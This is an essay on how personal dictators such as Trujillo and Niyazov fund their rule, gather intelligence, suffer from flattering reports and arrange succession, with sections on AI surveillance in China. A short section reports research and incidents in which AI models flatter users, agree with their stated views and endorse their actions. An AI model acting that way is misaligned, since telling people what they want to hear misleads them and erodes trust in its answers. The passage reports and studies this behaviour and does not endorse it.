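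Those owners are few and mostly foreign. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. In 2025 researchers at Oxford University found that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI, and that American and Chinese companies ran over 90 per cent of the centres that other organisations used for AI work. Governments also control chip sales. In November 2025 the United States authorised state-backed companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each, subject to security conditions.

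A company can also end a customer's access. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reports that the unit had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. According to *The Guardian*, the unit had already moved its data elsewhere, so the cut-off was only partly effective.

A ruler can reduce this dependence in advance. He can download a published model, which its developers cannot take back. Chips he has already bought will run for years after an embargo begins, although he will struggle to replace or repair them. Trujillo had no similar protection in the sugar trade, because the United States could stop paying the premium from one shipment to the next.

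Trujillo's career also shows that suppliers may not act against a bad customer. He kept his quota for years by being useful to Washington and lobbying Congress, and when relations soured he threatened to turn to a rival power. A ruler today might offer cheap electricity, land or a military base in exchange for chips, and play American suppliers off against Chinese ones. Turkmenistan, for example, could use its gas to power large data centres. This is speculative, but a ruler who sold power and rented land to foreign AI companies would have an income much like Niyazov's, since data centres need few permanent staff.

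Income of this kind could make a strike by businessmen or workers less dangerous to the ruler, but it would not by itself let him do without supporters. In the invented example, cutting the coalition from 100 people to 50 saved him only about $50,000 a year, and the cut would be safe only if 50 were enough to keep him in power. That depends mostly on whether machines can replace soldiers and officials. He would also come to depend on people he had not paid before, such as the engineers who run the data centres and the foreign companies that supply the parts.

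## Spying, flattery and false reports

A ruler with his own income still has to find out who is loyal, who is plotting against him and whether anyone carries out his orders. Elected governments learn much of this from newspapers, rival parties and election results. Trujillo and Niyazov controlled the newspapers and the results, so they depended on spies and on reports from officials who had good reason to tell them only what they wanted to hear.

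### Trujillo's secret police

In 1957 Trujillo put Johnny Abbes García in charge of military intelligence. Abbes centralised the spying and took the terror to new extremes, as Derby describes in *The Dictator's Seduction* (2009). A payroll of his service, the SIM, survives from late 1960 or early 1961. It was discovered when people stormed La 40, a prison where the SIM tortured detainees, and Fiallo Billini published it as *Nómina del Servicio de Inteligencia Militar (SIM)*.

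The SIM's payroll has about 350 entries. Most of the patrolmen received 100 pesos, apparently a month. The SIM also paid people in the international telephone service, the cable companies and the post office, including a translator. It paid agents or consuls in New York, Miami, Haiti and several Caribbean islands. Two informers at the docks got 30 pesos each, less than the SIM paid its servants. One entry is for an unnamed "prisoner of Pedernales", and another is for "M.P.D.", the initials of a small opposition party. The Trujillo family received 1,600 pesos "by superior order".

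The payroll understates the size of the service, because the alphabetical list of patrolmen breaks off at R and unpaid informers would not appear on it. In 1962 *Time* put the SIM's membership at several thousand, in a country of about three million people. If the true figure was 3,000, there was one member for every 1,000 Dominicans. East Germany's political police, the Stasi, had roughly one informer for every 90 people in the late 1980s. Harrison (2019), an economic historian, argues that communist states were unusual in using informers to watch large numbers of merely potential enemies, and that this helped them last longer than other dictatorships.

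The SIM could not watch everyone, so it made its presence obvious. Its agents drove around the capital in black Volkswagen Beetles and seized people in public. The regime also punished people arbitrarily. It treated "indifference" as opposition, and Derby notes that it tortured and killed relatives and associates of the accused, and sometimes attacked whole townships. Avoiding politics therefore did not keep people safe under Trujillo. They had to watch what they and their families said, which greatly reduced the surveillance the SIM had to do itself. A psychologist who ran a mental hospital in those years later argued that paranoia had become a national characteristic.

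In 1962 the Dominican attorney general gave a preliminary count of 5,700 people murdered or missing in the previous five years, or about one Dominican in 500.

Officials had little more security than anyone else. Civil servants had to sign a letter of resignation when they were hired, so Trujillo could dismiss them at any time. In the 1950s the newspaper *El Caribe* ran a letters column, Foro Público, that accused officials of disloyalty or private misconduct. The regime's own staff wrote many of the letters, and a mention could be the first sign that an official's career was over. *The Dictator's Seduction*, a review of Derby's book in Not Even Past, compares these accusations to the gossip that Caribbean communities traditionally use to keep members in line.

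All this effort produced surprisingly poor intelligence. In 1947 exiles and their Cuban allies spent months preparing to invade the Dominican Republic, and gathered on the islet of Cayo Confites. Trujillo had informants in the Dominican legation in Havana and in four consulates around the region, and he had hired a former Cuban police chief. Yet *Los servicios de inteligencia de Trujillo y Cayo Confites* (2020) finds that he remained badly informed about the plans throughout the nine months from the first recruitment until the Cuban navy stopped the ships. Informers who earn their living from reports have to keep producing them even when they know nothing.

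### Personality cults as a test of obedience

Trujillo's subjects also had to praise him. They hung his photograph in their homes and shops, along with signs such as "God and Trujillo are my faith". The country had more than 1,800 busts of him. He created over a hundred holidays, though as the country's largest employer he lost working days to them.

Chehabi and Linz regard such a ruler's ideology as window dressing. They note that these rulers like to be thought of as great thinkers and publish many books, mostly ghostwritten. The last Shah of Iran had schools teach his *White Revolution* as a subject in two grades. Derby objects that Dominicans could not treat their regime's ceremonies as a comic opera, because people who stayed away risked economic pressure or death. Both views can be right, since the ceremonies disciplined the ruler's subjects even though his doctrine did not guide his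 policies.

Niyazov went further with the *Ruhnama*, or "Book of the Soul", which appeared in two volumes in 2001 and 2004. It mixes Turkmen history, much of it legendary, with moral advice and stories from his own life. Schools and universities made it a central subject, and people had to answer questions about it to get a government job or a driving licence. He renamed September after the book. In 2006 he announced that anyone who read it three times would go to heaven. Several foreign companies that wanted contracts in Turkmenistan paid for translations.

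A book like the *Ruhnama* is useful to a ruler even if nobody believes it. In *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999), the political scientist Lisa Wedeen studied the cult of Hafez al-Assad in Syria, where officials called him the country's "premier pharmacist". She argued that such claims worked because they were absurd. A person who repeats a reasonable statement may simply agree with it, but one who repeats an absurd statement in public shows his neighbours that he will obey. A teacher in Ashgabat who drilled children in the *Ruhnama* also helped enforce the cult, whatever she thought of the book.

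When a ruler forces officials to flatter him, he learns whether they obey but very little about whether they are loyal. Suppose that 20 per cent of officials support him. If flattery is optional, perhaps 90 per cent of the supporters and 40 per cent of the others will praise him. Supporters then make up 36 per cent of those who praise him, so praise is a weak sign of loyalty. Now suppose he jails anyone who stays silent, so all the supporters and 99 per cent of the others praise him. Supporters then make up only about 20 per cent of those who praise him, the same share as among officials in general. He can easily catch the few who still refuse, but he learns almost nothing about the rest from their praise.

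### Preference falsification and the dictator's dilemma

The economist Timur Kuran called this behaviour preference falsification, which means saying in public what is safe instead of what one believes. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) and earlier articles, he used it to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone, including the people who take part in them.

In Kuran's model, each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must already be protesting before he will join. His example is a society of ten people with thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. The first person protests regardless, which makes 10 per cent. Nobody else will join at 10 per cent, so the protest stops there. If a bad week lowers one person's threshold from 20 to 10, he joins too, which makes 20 per cent. That is enough for the other person with a threshold of 20, who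 brings the total to 30, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. A small change in one person's threshold can therefore start a revolution, and no one could have predicted it, because the thresholds are private.

Kuran's evidence came mainly from eastern Europe. Four months after the Berlin Wall fell, a polling institute asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a revolution. Five per cent said yes, and 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise. The Stasi's informers had reported widespread discontent, but they too had given the government little warning.

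Trujillo's subjects seem to have chosen carefully what to complain about. At his world's fair in 1955, contestants for Miss Dominican Republic threw bottles and chairs when the daughter of a regime insider won. Derby calls this one of the most audacious protests of the period. Nobody objected to the fair's queen, Trujillo's sixteen-year-old daughter Angelita, because everyone understood that her selection was not open to discussion.

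Derby, however, doubts that most Dominicans were consciously lying, because they had no free press and little to compare the propaganda with. Many depended on the regime for a job or a house and preferred not to examine what they thought. People who have never formed a private opinion cannot be hiding one, so a ruler may have fewer secret enemies than Kuran's model suggests, but also fewer real supporters.

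In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the Canadian economist Ronald Wintrobe described the same problem from the ruler's side. The more people fear a ruler, the less he can learn about who really supports him, which Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma. Repression removes open enemies and makes the others better at hiding, which gives the ruler more reason to fear them and repress more. Wintrobe thought rulers deal with this partly by overpaying. If a general earns far more than he could anywhere else, the ruler can rely on his self-interest without knowing his opinions. This may be expensive, and the ruler still has to guess how much is enough.

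A ruler could learn more by allowing some criticism. In 2009 Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin argued that a dictator can learn from a free press which officials are failing, but that a free press also helps citizens to organise against him. A ruler who relies on taxes needs competent officials and may accept the risk. One with oil or gas can better tolerate bad administration. The researchers compared countries over time and found that the press was less free in dictatorships with more oil. Niyazov's gas money freed him from relying on taxpayers and, if they are right, also let him survive without knowing what was happening in his own country.

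### Why an insecure ruler prefers weaker ministers

A ruler who cannot judge people's loyalty may appoint less able people because they are less likely to betray him. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) sets out the reasoning. Plotters often need help from someone close to the ruler, such as a minister or the head of the guard. An able minister can tell a serious plot from a hopeless one, so he can wait for one that will succeed. A less able minister cannot tell them apart, so if most plots fail, he does best to refuse them all.

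An invented example simplifies their model. To a minister, joining a plot is worth 100 if it succeeds and minus 100 if it fails, while staying loyal is worth 10. An able minister correctly predicts whether a plot will succeed nine times out of ten. A less able one knows only how plots turn out on average.

| Ruler's position | Share of plots that would succeed | Able minister's estimate for a plot that looks strong | Value of joining it, able minister | Value of joining any plot, less able minister |
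|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 2 per cent | 16 per cent | −69 | −96 |
| Insecure | 20 per cent | 69 per cent | +38 | −60 |

Only a secure ruler can safely appoint the able minister, because even a plot that looks strong will probably fail against him. An insecure ruler has to do without the able minister's advice, although he needs it most. If more than 55 per cent of plots would succeed, he cannot rely on the less able minister either, because joining a plot is then worth more than 10 even to someone who cannot tell strong plots from weak ones.

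Alexei Zakharov, another economist, reached a similar conclusion in 2016 with a different argument. He argued that mediocre ministers will fight harder to save a ruler because they owe everything to him, while able ones can expect jobs under his successor. Chehabi and Linz give two examples that fit this argument. Marcos made his driver, Fabian Ver, chief of staff of the Philippine armed forces, and Jean-Bédel Bokassa of the Central African Republic promoted a sublieutenant to air force general for slapping a Frenchman who had been rude to him.

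These are anecdotes, and a ruler who fears a foreign enemy more than his own officers may choose differently, as Saddam Hussein did when he relied on competent generals in the later years of the war with Iran. The argument probably applies best to posts from which a minister could help a coup. A ruler has less obvious reason to want an incompetent health minister, but he may still get one if he chooses every official for obedience. Niyazov also dismissed people so often that few had time to learn their jobs.

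### What Niyazov's officials did not tell him

Turkmen farmers grew wheat and cotton to government targets. Farm managers reported to district heads, district heads to the five regional governors, and the governors to Niyazov, who blamed them publicly when the harvest fell short. Each of them could see that he would lose his job immediately if he reported a bad harvest honestly, but might never be caught if he lied.

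Small exaggerations compound as reports move up. If managers, district heads and governors each add 15 per cent, a harvest of 100 tonnes is reported to the president as 152. He may suspect that the figure is too high, but he cannot correct it unless he knows how much each of them added. Niyazov dismissed five governors for such exaggeration in 2006, but their replacements faced the same targets, so they had reason to keep exaggerating and to hide it better.

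The failure in health care was different because the bad idea came from Niyazov himself. His government dismissed about 15,000 health workers, or about three for every 1,000 inhabitants. Human Rights Watch's *Health and Human Rights Organizations Condemn Turkmenistan Plan to Close Hospitals* (2005) dates the dismissals to 2003, while Open Society Foundations' *Public Health Crisis in Turkmenistan* dates them to 2004. Army conscripts replaced many of the workers, including nurses and orderlies.

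On 28 February 2005, at a meeting with local officials, Niyazov asked why Turkmenistan needed hospitals outside the capital, since sick people could come to Ashgabat. He also asked why good specialists should be wasted on villages, according to IWPR's *Turkmenbashi Wields The Axe* (2005). About 90 per cent of the population lived outside Ashgabat, in a country twice the size of Britain. The government had already closed local clinics and told their patients to use the regional hospitals he now wanted to shut.

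Erika Dailey, who followed Turkmenistan for the Open Society Institute, told the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL that the remark was fairly casual but overzealous bureaucrats might carry it out anyway. An official in that room had no safe way to ask whether the president meant it. He could obey by closing a hospital, but if he waited, he risked sabotaging a serious order. A later RFE/RL report states that Niyazov did close all the regional hospitals. Reports from early 2005 describe a proposal or a decision, so it is hard to tell how many closed and when.

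Officials also hid the results. *The effects of dictatorship on health* (Rechel and McKee, 2007) draws on published reports and interviews with exiles and foreign staff to describe a policy of secrecy and denial. In 2000 the government stopped sending some health statistics to the World Health Organization. Opposition groups reported that from May 2004 secret instructions forbade doctors to mention diseases such as cholera, measles and tuberculosis, even on death certificates. When plague reportedly killed up to ten people that summer, doctors had orders to record the cause as food poisoning. By 2004 the country had registered a total of five HIV infections, while the United Nations estimated that up to 1,000 people might be living with the virus in 2005.

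Some of this evidence comes from Niyazov's enemies, and not all of it agrees. Rechel and McKee point out that the government kept publishing figures for tuberculosis, one of the diseases doctors were supposedly not allowed to name. The evidence on health outcomes is clearer. Open Society Foundations gives an estimate of 76 infant deaths per 1,000 births, sixteen times the European Union's rate.

Niyazov also cut compulsory education from ten years to nine in 2002, and the number of university students fell sharply. He had universities replace much of their teaching with work experience, and in 2004 the government stopped recognising most foreign degrees. Rechel and McKee report that medical lecturers taught in Turkmen even though they could barely speak it and had no Turkmen words for many medical terms. The country was therefore producing fewer people who could have told Niyazov what was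 going wrong.

Gurbanguly Berdymukhammedov, a dentist, was minister of health during these years. After he succeeded Niyazov, he spent tens of millions of dollars on modernising health care. Perhaps he had disagreed with the cuts all along and kept quiet, which would be preference falsification at the top of the government. He may equally have wanted an easy way to become popular. Either way, carrying out the president's orders kept him in a government that dismissed nearly everyone else.

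### What AI surveillance can and cannot find out

The best evidence that AI helps a dictatorship control its people comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts. It identifies contracts in which police and other security agencies bought facial-recognition systems, and compares 344 prefectures (the level of government below a province) quarter by quarter.

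Local governments bought more of this technology after unrest. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, was followed by a rise in purchases of about 0.2 standard deviations the next quarter. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether the unrest caused the purchases. Thunder and rain, for example, affect whether people go out to protest, but should not by themselves make a police department buy software. This method gave a larger estimated effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

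To test whether the systems worked, they again used the weather, measuring how much weather that favours protest raised unrest in each prefecture. Simply comparing places with more and less AI would have been misleading, because places that expect trouble buy more of it. One standard deviation more police AI reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. The reduction was about half when police had also bought high-resolution cameras, though cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as banks and schools, had no clear effect, which suggests that the police systems themselves were responsible, rather than a general enthusiasm for technology.

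Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This has been demonstrated for one technology in one country, but the main estimate is fairly imprecise and the unrest figures come from news reports. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

Surveillance may also change how a government treats people who do not protest. In 2021 the political scientist Xu Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they installed digital surveillance systems. Arrests of activists and spending on public security rose, while spending on public goods fell. He argued that a government that can identify its most determined opponents has less need to keep everyone else content.

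Trujillo or Niyazov would have struggled to copy China's facial-recognition surveillance. Beraja and colleagues counted 7,837 Chinese companies that produce facial-recognition AI, and one police contract called for a system covering at least 30 million people. Such a system needs accurate identity records and staff who maintain them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six surveillance, policing and military systems in countries from the United States to China and Russia. One feature that made them useful for authoritarian purposes was centralised government data that security agencies could take over. A government that conceals cholera and invents harvest figures may not have accurate records. But Trujillo made Dominicans carry an identity card, a military service card and a party card, so a personal ruler can build a decent register when he cares about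 it.

He can also buy surveillance technology from abroad. In a related paper, Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese facial-recognition technology, particularly in years of unrest. Uganda, which Yoweri Museveni has ruled since 1986, bought a camera network from the Chinese company Huawei. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan officials break into opposition leader Bobi Wine's messages, which Huawei denied. If the report is accurate, the government had the equipment but still needed foreigners to help use it.

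Officials in a weak personal regime may also use an AI surveillance system for themselves. A Tonton Macoute with access to the cameras could have extorted money from many more people. In 2019 the *South China Morning Post* reported that an experimental Chinese AI system had flagged 8,721 officials for possible corruption, and that several local governments had switched it off. Officials resisted AI monitoring even in a disciplined party-state. Security chiefs were so dangerous to Niyazov because they knew more about his circle than anyone else did, and whoever ran an AI surveillance system in a regime like his would be in the same position. This is speculative, since nobody has studied AI surveillance inside such a regime.

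Facial recognition shows who was at a protest, but not what people think when there is no protest. Software that reads private messages comes closer to showing that, and there is evidence that security services want it. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to help develop a tool for monitoring social media posts about protests and reporting them to Chinese authorities. But people who know that a machine reads everything they write will write what is safe. If AI suppresses protest by frightening people, it makes preference falsification worse, and the ruler may lose one of the few reliable signs he had of what people think.

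### Whether AI would give a ruler better advice

An insecure ruler cannot safely appoint an able adviser. An AI system could appeal to him as a substitute because it has no family to protect and no wish to become president. But chatbots also flatter people, for reasons that have little to do with fear.

Developers train AI assistants partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that all five assistants they tested tended to adjust their answers to match the user's stated views. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it praised users excessively. Later that year Myra Cheng and colleagues found that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did, and that users trusted the flattering answers more.

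Developers have since worked to reduce flattery, and results for older models may not hold for the latest ones. But a ruler can undo the improvement by trying several systems and keeping the one he likes, much as he chooses ministers. If he has a model adapted for his own use, the engineers who adapt it will be his employees. If Niyazov had kept getting answers that the *Ruhnama* was nonsense, the system's engineer would have been in the same danger as a governor with a poor harvest. The engineers' fear can therefore affect the AI's answers through the way they build and configure it. This is an inference from how these regimes treated their officials, and no one has observed it.

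Censorship can distort a model through its training data, before anyone adjusts the model itself. In 2021 Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts trained language software on two Chinese online encyclopedias, the censored Baidu Baike and the uncensored Chinese Wikipedia. The software represents each word as a list of numbers, with words used in similar ways placed close together. Words such as "democracy" were closer to negative terms in the version trained on Baidu Baike than in the one trained on Wikipedia. Programs built on the two versions also judged the same news headlines differently.

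Yang later argued that this creates a digital form of the dictator's dilemma. People in a repressive country censor themselves, so their data contain less information about dissent, and an AI system trained on those data is worse at recognising it. In his experiments with systems that imitate Chinese censorship, more repression made the AI less accurate. Data from freer countries partly restored its accuracy, which would give a ruler a reason to want the internet in those countries to stay open.

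The effect could be severe in a small language. The state and its newspapers probably wrote most of the Turkmen text that a model could learn from, including the *Ruhnama*. A president who asked about his country in Turkmen might get his own propaganda back. He could avoid some of this by using a foreign model in Russian or English, if he wanted to.

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace made the broader case in *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. They argued that machine learning depends on feedback, in reply to the many writers who had expected AI to help dictators plan and govern at least as well as democracies do. If a system makes bad decisions in a democracy, journalists, courts and voters may expose them. A dictator has silenced those people, so the system's mistakes become part of the data it learns from next, and because the system seems objective,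 he trusts its mistakes more. They worried that this would make autocracies more dangerous to other countries as well as to their own people.

Their argument is plausible but largely untested. Beraja and colleagues' findings count against a strong version of it, because AI did help Chinese police in a repressive country with censored media. But recognising a face is much easier than judging a policy. The police soon learn whether they have the right man, while nobody may ever tell the ruler that his reform has failed. China's history also shows that a strong party does not prevent false reports. Between 1958 and 1961, officials competed to report impossible grain harvests, the government took grain as if the reports were true, and tens of millions of people starved.

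AI might have helped most with that kind of error, since satellites can measure crops without relying on a governor's report. In 2022 the economist Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of how bright countries' lights were at night. He estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly economic growth by about 35 per cent. A ruler today could buy similar measurements of his wheat fields and catch a false report within weeks. He would not have to trust his governors, and they would have less to gain from lying.

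Better advice can correct a ruler's mistakes only if he regards them as mistakes. Satellites would not have stopped Niyazov from closing the hospitals outside Ashgabat. He knew that most of his people lived there, and he could have worked out what would happen to a sick farmer several hundred kilometres from a doctor. He seems to have been indifferent more than ignorant, and his income from gas allowed him to be.

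## How power passed to sons and successors

Niyazov had a German surgeon for his heart disease, but he died on 21 December 2006, aged 66. Any ruler who isn't overthrown eventually dies in office, and someone has to succeed him. In most monarchies custom determines the successor, and in a one-party state a committee can choose one. But a sultanistic ruler has usually weakened every body that could choose his successor or make others accept the choice.

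### Why naming an heir is dangerous

When a ruler names no heir, each general and minister has to guess whom the others will back. If he guesses wrong, he could lose his job or his life, so he may decide to arrest his rivals before they arrest him.

If the ruler names an heir, ambitious people start to gather around the man who will soon be handing out the jobs. The political scientist John Herz wrote about this danger in 1952, and it is now known as the crown prince problem. *Last Step to the Throne* describes it as a trade-off, because an heir needs some power to take over smoothly but may use it to take over early. Other members of the elite may also reject the choice. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) give two examples in *After Putin*. Many observers think Hosni Mubarak's plan to leave Egypt to his son Gamal set off the elite unrest that preceded the 2011 revolution. In Zimbabwe, the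 army removed Robert Mugabe when he seemed to be preparing for his wife to succeed him.

Choosing a son as successor may reduce both dangers. *The Logic of Hereditary Rule* summarises the economist Gordon Tullock's argument, in his 1987 book *Autocracy*, that hereditary succession suits the elite as well as the ruler because it avoids a struggle for power. A son is also young enough to wait to inherit.

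An invented example shows why age matters. A 70-year-old ruler will probably live ten more years, and his successor will rule until the age of 80. A coup has a 60 per cent chance of success, and a plotter who fails gets nothing.

| Heir | Years in power if he waits | Expected years in power if he strikes now |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy aged 60 | 10 | 12 |
| Son aged 35 | 35 | 27 |

Unlike the deputy, the son does better to wait than to strike, but only if he believes he will still be the heir in ten years. If he puts the chance of that at 70 per cent, waiting is worth only 24.5 years to him, and he should strike too. A ruler who dismisses people on a whim therefore makes his heir more dangerous, although a son is probably harder to dismiss than a minister.

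Relatives closer to the ruler's age have less reason to wait for the succession. *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (Brownlee, 2007) mentions three who did not wait. Trujillo's brother Petán plotted to seize power in the mid-1930s, and Trujillo repeatedly posted him abroad. Hafez al-Assad survived a coup attempt by his brother Rifaat. In Equatorial Guinea, Teodoro Obiang overthrew and replaced his uncle in 1979.

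### Two families that kept power

Somoza García's sons already held the posts they needed to take over when their father died. Rigoberto López Pérez, a young poet, shot Somoza García at a party in León on 21 September 1956, and the dictator died eight days later in an American hospital in the Panama Canal Zone. Luis, the elder son, presided over Congress and was next in line under the constitution. Congress made him acting president, and the following February he won an election without a serious opponent. Anastasio, his brother, already ran the National Guard, which rounded up the family's opponents.

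Luis had a legal claim to the presidency, while his brother Anastasio controlled the troops. They disagreed about how openly the family should rule. Luis restored the constitutional ban on relatives succeeding one another, and in 1963 a family ally, René Schick, became president. Anastasio wanted the office himself and won it in February 1967. Luis died of a heart attack that April, before Anastasio was sworn in, and nobody left in the family had the standing to restrain him.

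Jean-Claude Duvalier had no such preparation. His father, François, who had diabetes and heart disease, waited until January 1971 to settle the succession. He then had the constitution amended to let him name his successor and to lower the minimum age for a president from 40 to 18. A referendum approved the change by an official count of about 2.4 million votes to practically none. François died on 21 April, and his 19-year-old son took over at once.

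The late announcement gave courtiers and rivals under three months to organise. Jean-Claude's inexperience may also have helped the succession, because older insiders could expect to govern through him. At first his mother, Simone, and the interior minister, Luckner Cambronne, did so. His eldest sister, Marie-Denise, knew more about politics and had worked as their father's secretary, but she was married to a colonel, and the couple would have been much harder for the insiders to manage. Cambronne lost his post in 1972 and went into exile. The feared power struggle did take place, but it was small, stayed inside the palace, and came after Jean-Claude had become president.

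Chehabi and Linz report that the United States also helped by stationing two warships between Haiti and the American mainland to stop exiles from returning during the handover.

### Ramfis Trujillo's six months

Trujillo gave his son Ramfis military rank from childhood but never arranged when or how Ramfis would take over. Ramfis had shown little interest in the work. At the US Army's staff college in Kansas in the late 1950s, he became better known for his presents to film actresses than for his studies, and he left without a diploma.

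Ramfis Trujillo was in Paris when assassins killed his father, the Dominican dictator Rafael Trujillo, on 30 May 1961. He flew home and took command of the armed forces, while Joaquín Balaguer, the civilian his father had installed the year before, stayed on as president. The secret police caught most of the plotters. So far the succession had worked. Tullock later asked why it had taken direct American intervention to stop Ramfis from keeping control of the country.

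The Trujillo family struggled to keep power after Trujillo's death largely because it had already lost the backing of the United States. In August 1960 the Organization of American States had imposed sanctions on the Dominican Republic because Trujillo's agents had tried to kill the president of Venezuela. The United States would not support lifting them while the family still controlled the army. Ramfis and Balaguer tried to satisfy the Americans by letting exiles return and opposition parties organise, but this also brought protesters into the streets. Two of Trujillo's brothers, Héctor and Petán, opposed the concessions.

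Ramfis could live comfortably abroad, but most of his officers could not. In mid-November he resigned his command, had six imprisoned plotters killed and left by sea. His uncles tried to take his place. The United States sent warships within sight of the capital, an air force general rebelled, and the uncles left within days.

American warships protected Jean-Claude Duvalier's succession but threatened the Trujillos', so the two cases can't show how much the heirs' abilities mattered. Ramfis does seem to have been less determined than his father, but he might have lasted for years with the foreign support Jean-Claude had.

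### Turkmenistan after Niyazov

Niyazov did not prepare his son, who spent much of his time abroad, or anyone else for the presidency. Under the constitution, the speaker of parliament, Öwezgeldi Ataýew, should have become acting president, but prosecutors opened a criminal case against him on the day Niyazov's death was announced. The State Security Council, which brought together the heads of the armed services, gave the post to Gurbanguly Berdymukhammedov, the health minister and deputy head of the government. The constitution also barred an acting president from standing for election, so the People's Council removed the ban within a week. In February 2007 Berdymukhammedov won 89 per cent of the vote against five other members of the ruling party.

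Accounts of these days usually give the main role to Akmurad Rejepov, who commanded the presidential guard. He and the other security chiefs presumably liked that Berdymukhammedov, a dentist, had no soldiers of his own. Moscow had similarly picked Niyazov in 1985 because he had no strong following. Both choices backfired because even a weak candidate gains the power to appoint and dismiss people as soon as he takes office. Berdymukhammedov dismissed Rejepov within a few months, and Rejepov reportedly received a long prison sentence.

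Berdymukhammedov kept Niyazov's system but reversed many of his personal decisions. He restored the old names of the months and the tenth year of schooling. He gradually dropped the *Ruhnama* from lessons and moved Niyazov's gold statue, which turned to face the sun, from the centre of Ashgabat to the outskirts. He then began a cult of his own. He took the title Arkadag, or Protector, and in 2015 a gold statue of him on horseback went up in the capital.

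Berdymukhammedov groomed his son Serdar for the presidency. Between 2018 and 2021 Serdar was deputy foreign minister, a provincial governor, industry minister and deputy prime minister. In September 2021 he turned 40, the minimum age for a president.

Events in neighbouring Kazakhstan then showed the risk of choosing an heir from outside the family. Nursultan Nazarbayev had handed the presidency to an ally, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, in 2019 but stayed on as chairman of the Security Council. According to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, Tokayev used the protests of January 2022 to force Nazarbayev out of that post and arrest his associates, while the rest of the elite hurried to declare their loyalty to Tokayev. The following month Berdymukhammedov announced an early election in Turkmenistan, and in March his son Serdar won it with 73 per cent of the vote. The Kazakh crisis may have affected the timing,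 but it cannot explain why Berdymukhammedov chose Serdar, whose rise had begun years earlier.

In January 2023 a constitutional change made the People's Council the highest body in the country, with the father as its chairman, and he received the title of National Leader. He was still chairman in late 2025. That December Serdar hosted Vladimir Putin and other presidents in Ashgabat for the thirtieth anniversary of Turkmenistan's neutrality. Serdar holds the presidency, but the handover will be complete only when he has to control the security services without his father.

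### Are heirs weaker than founders?

Chehabi and Linz observe that the founder of a sultanistic regime is often politically shrewder than his son. Their examples include the Trujillos, Duvaliers and Somozas, the two Pahlavi shahs of Iran, the Ceaușescus in Romania and perhaps the first two Kims in North Korea. This is unsurprising, since a founder has to defeat rivals to reach power and a son who inherits it does not.

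Time in power gives a less clear picture.

| Family | Founder's years in power | Son's or sons' years in power |
|---|---|---|
| Somoza | 20 | 23 |
| Duvalier | 13½ | 15 |
| Pahlavi | 16 | 37 |
| Kim (first two rulers) | 46 | 17 |
| Trujillo | 31 | Under six months |

In three of these five families the sons lasted longer than the founder. They may still have been less able, since an heir can rely for years on the army, income and foreign friendships that his father built. Founders also look better in hindsight because when a family regime falls after a succession, an heir is always the one in power. First impressions of heirs are unreliable too. Al Majalla's *From Bashar al-Assad to Mojtaba Khamenei* notes that Syria's Bashar al-Assad at first looked like little more than a stopgap and then ruled for 24 years. It compares the two men because Iran's leadership has also passed from father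 to son, in a republic created by a revolution against the shahs.

A ruler's family can gain power long before he dies. Chehabi and Linz attribute this to the lack of an accepted successor. Everyone around an ageing ruler has something to lose from a handover, so they agree to put it off, and he stays in office after he can no longer do the job. Whoever sees him every day can then influence his decisions. In Tunisia in the mid-1980s, President Habib Bourguiba's niece screened all his visitors and drove his wife into exile. She, his chief of staff and his doctor became his closest advisers and worked against the prime minister, who wanted an understanding with the opposition. The security chief, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, eventually removed Bourguiba in a palace coup. Chehabi and Linz note that the military regimes of Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay avoided this decay by ruling collectively and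 limiting each president's term.

### How often sons succeed and regimes survive

Four successions are too few to show what usually happens. Brownlee collected data on 258 rulers outside monarchies who held power for at least three years since the Second World War, and found 22 cases in which a son might have followed his father. He expected that whether the son took over would depend on how the father had come to power. If a party had chosen the father, the elite already had a way of choosing the next leader. If the father had founded the party himself, nobody had practice in choosing a ruler, and a son was the easiest person to agree on.

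The results fit this fairly well. Sons took office in five of the seven cases where the ruler came before the party, but in only three of the fifteen where the party came first. If the order made no difference, a gap this large in that direction would arise by chance about three times in a hundred.

Brownlee reports that institutional history accounts for 77 per cent of the outcomes, or 17 of 22 cases. It correctly predicts five sons who took office and twelve who did not. Guessing that no son would succeed his father would have been right in 14 cases, or 64 per cent, so knowing about the party adds only three correct predictions.

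Trujillo created the Dominican Party after he took power, so his son's accession fits the theory. The Somozas are an exception, because Nicaragua's Liberal Party was much older than their rule. Brownlee excludes Haiti under his eligibility rules for sons, but says that including it would strengthen the pattern. Ramfis Trujillo seems to be among the eight sons Brownlee counts as successful, so a son counts if he takes power, even if he doesn't keep it.

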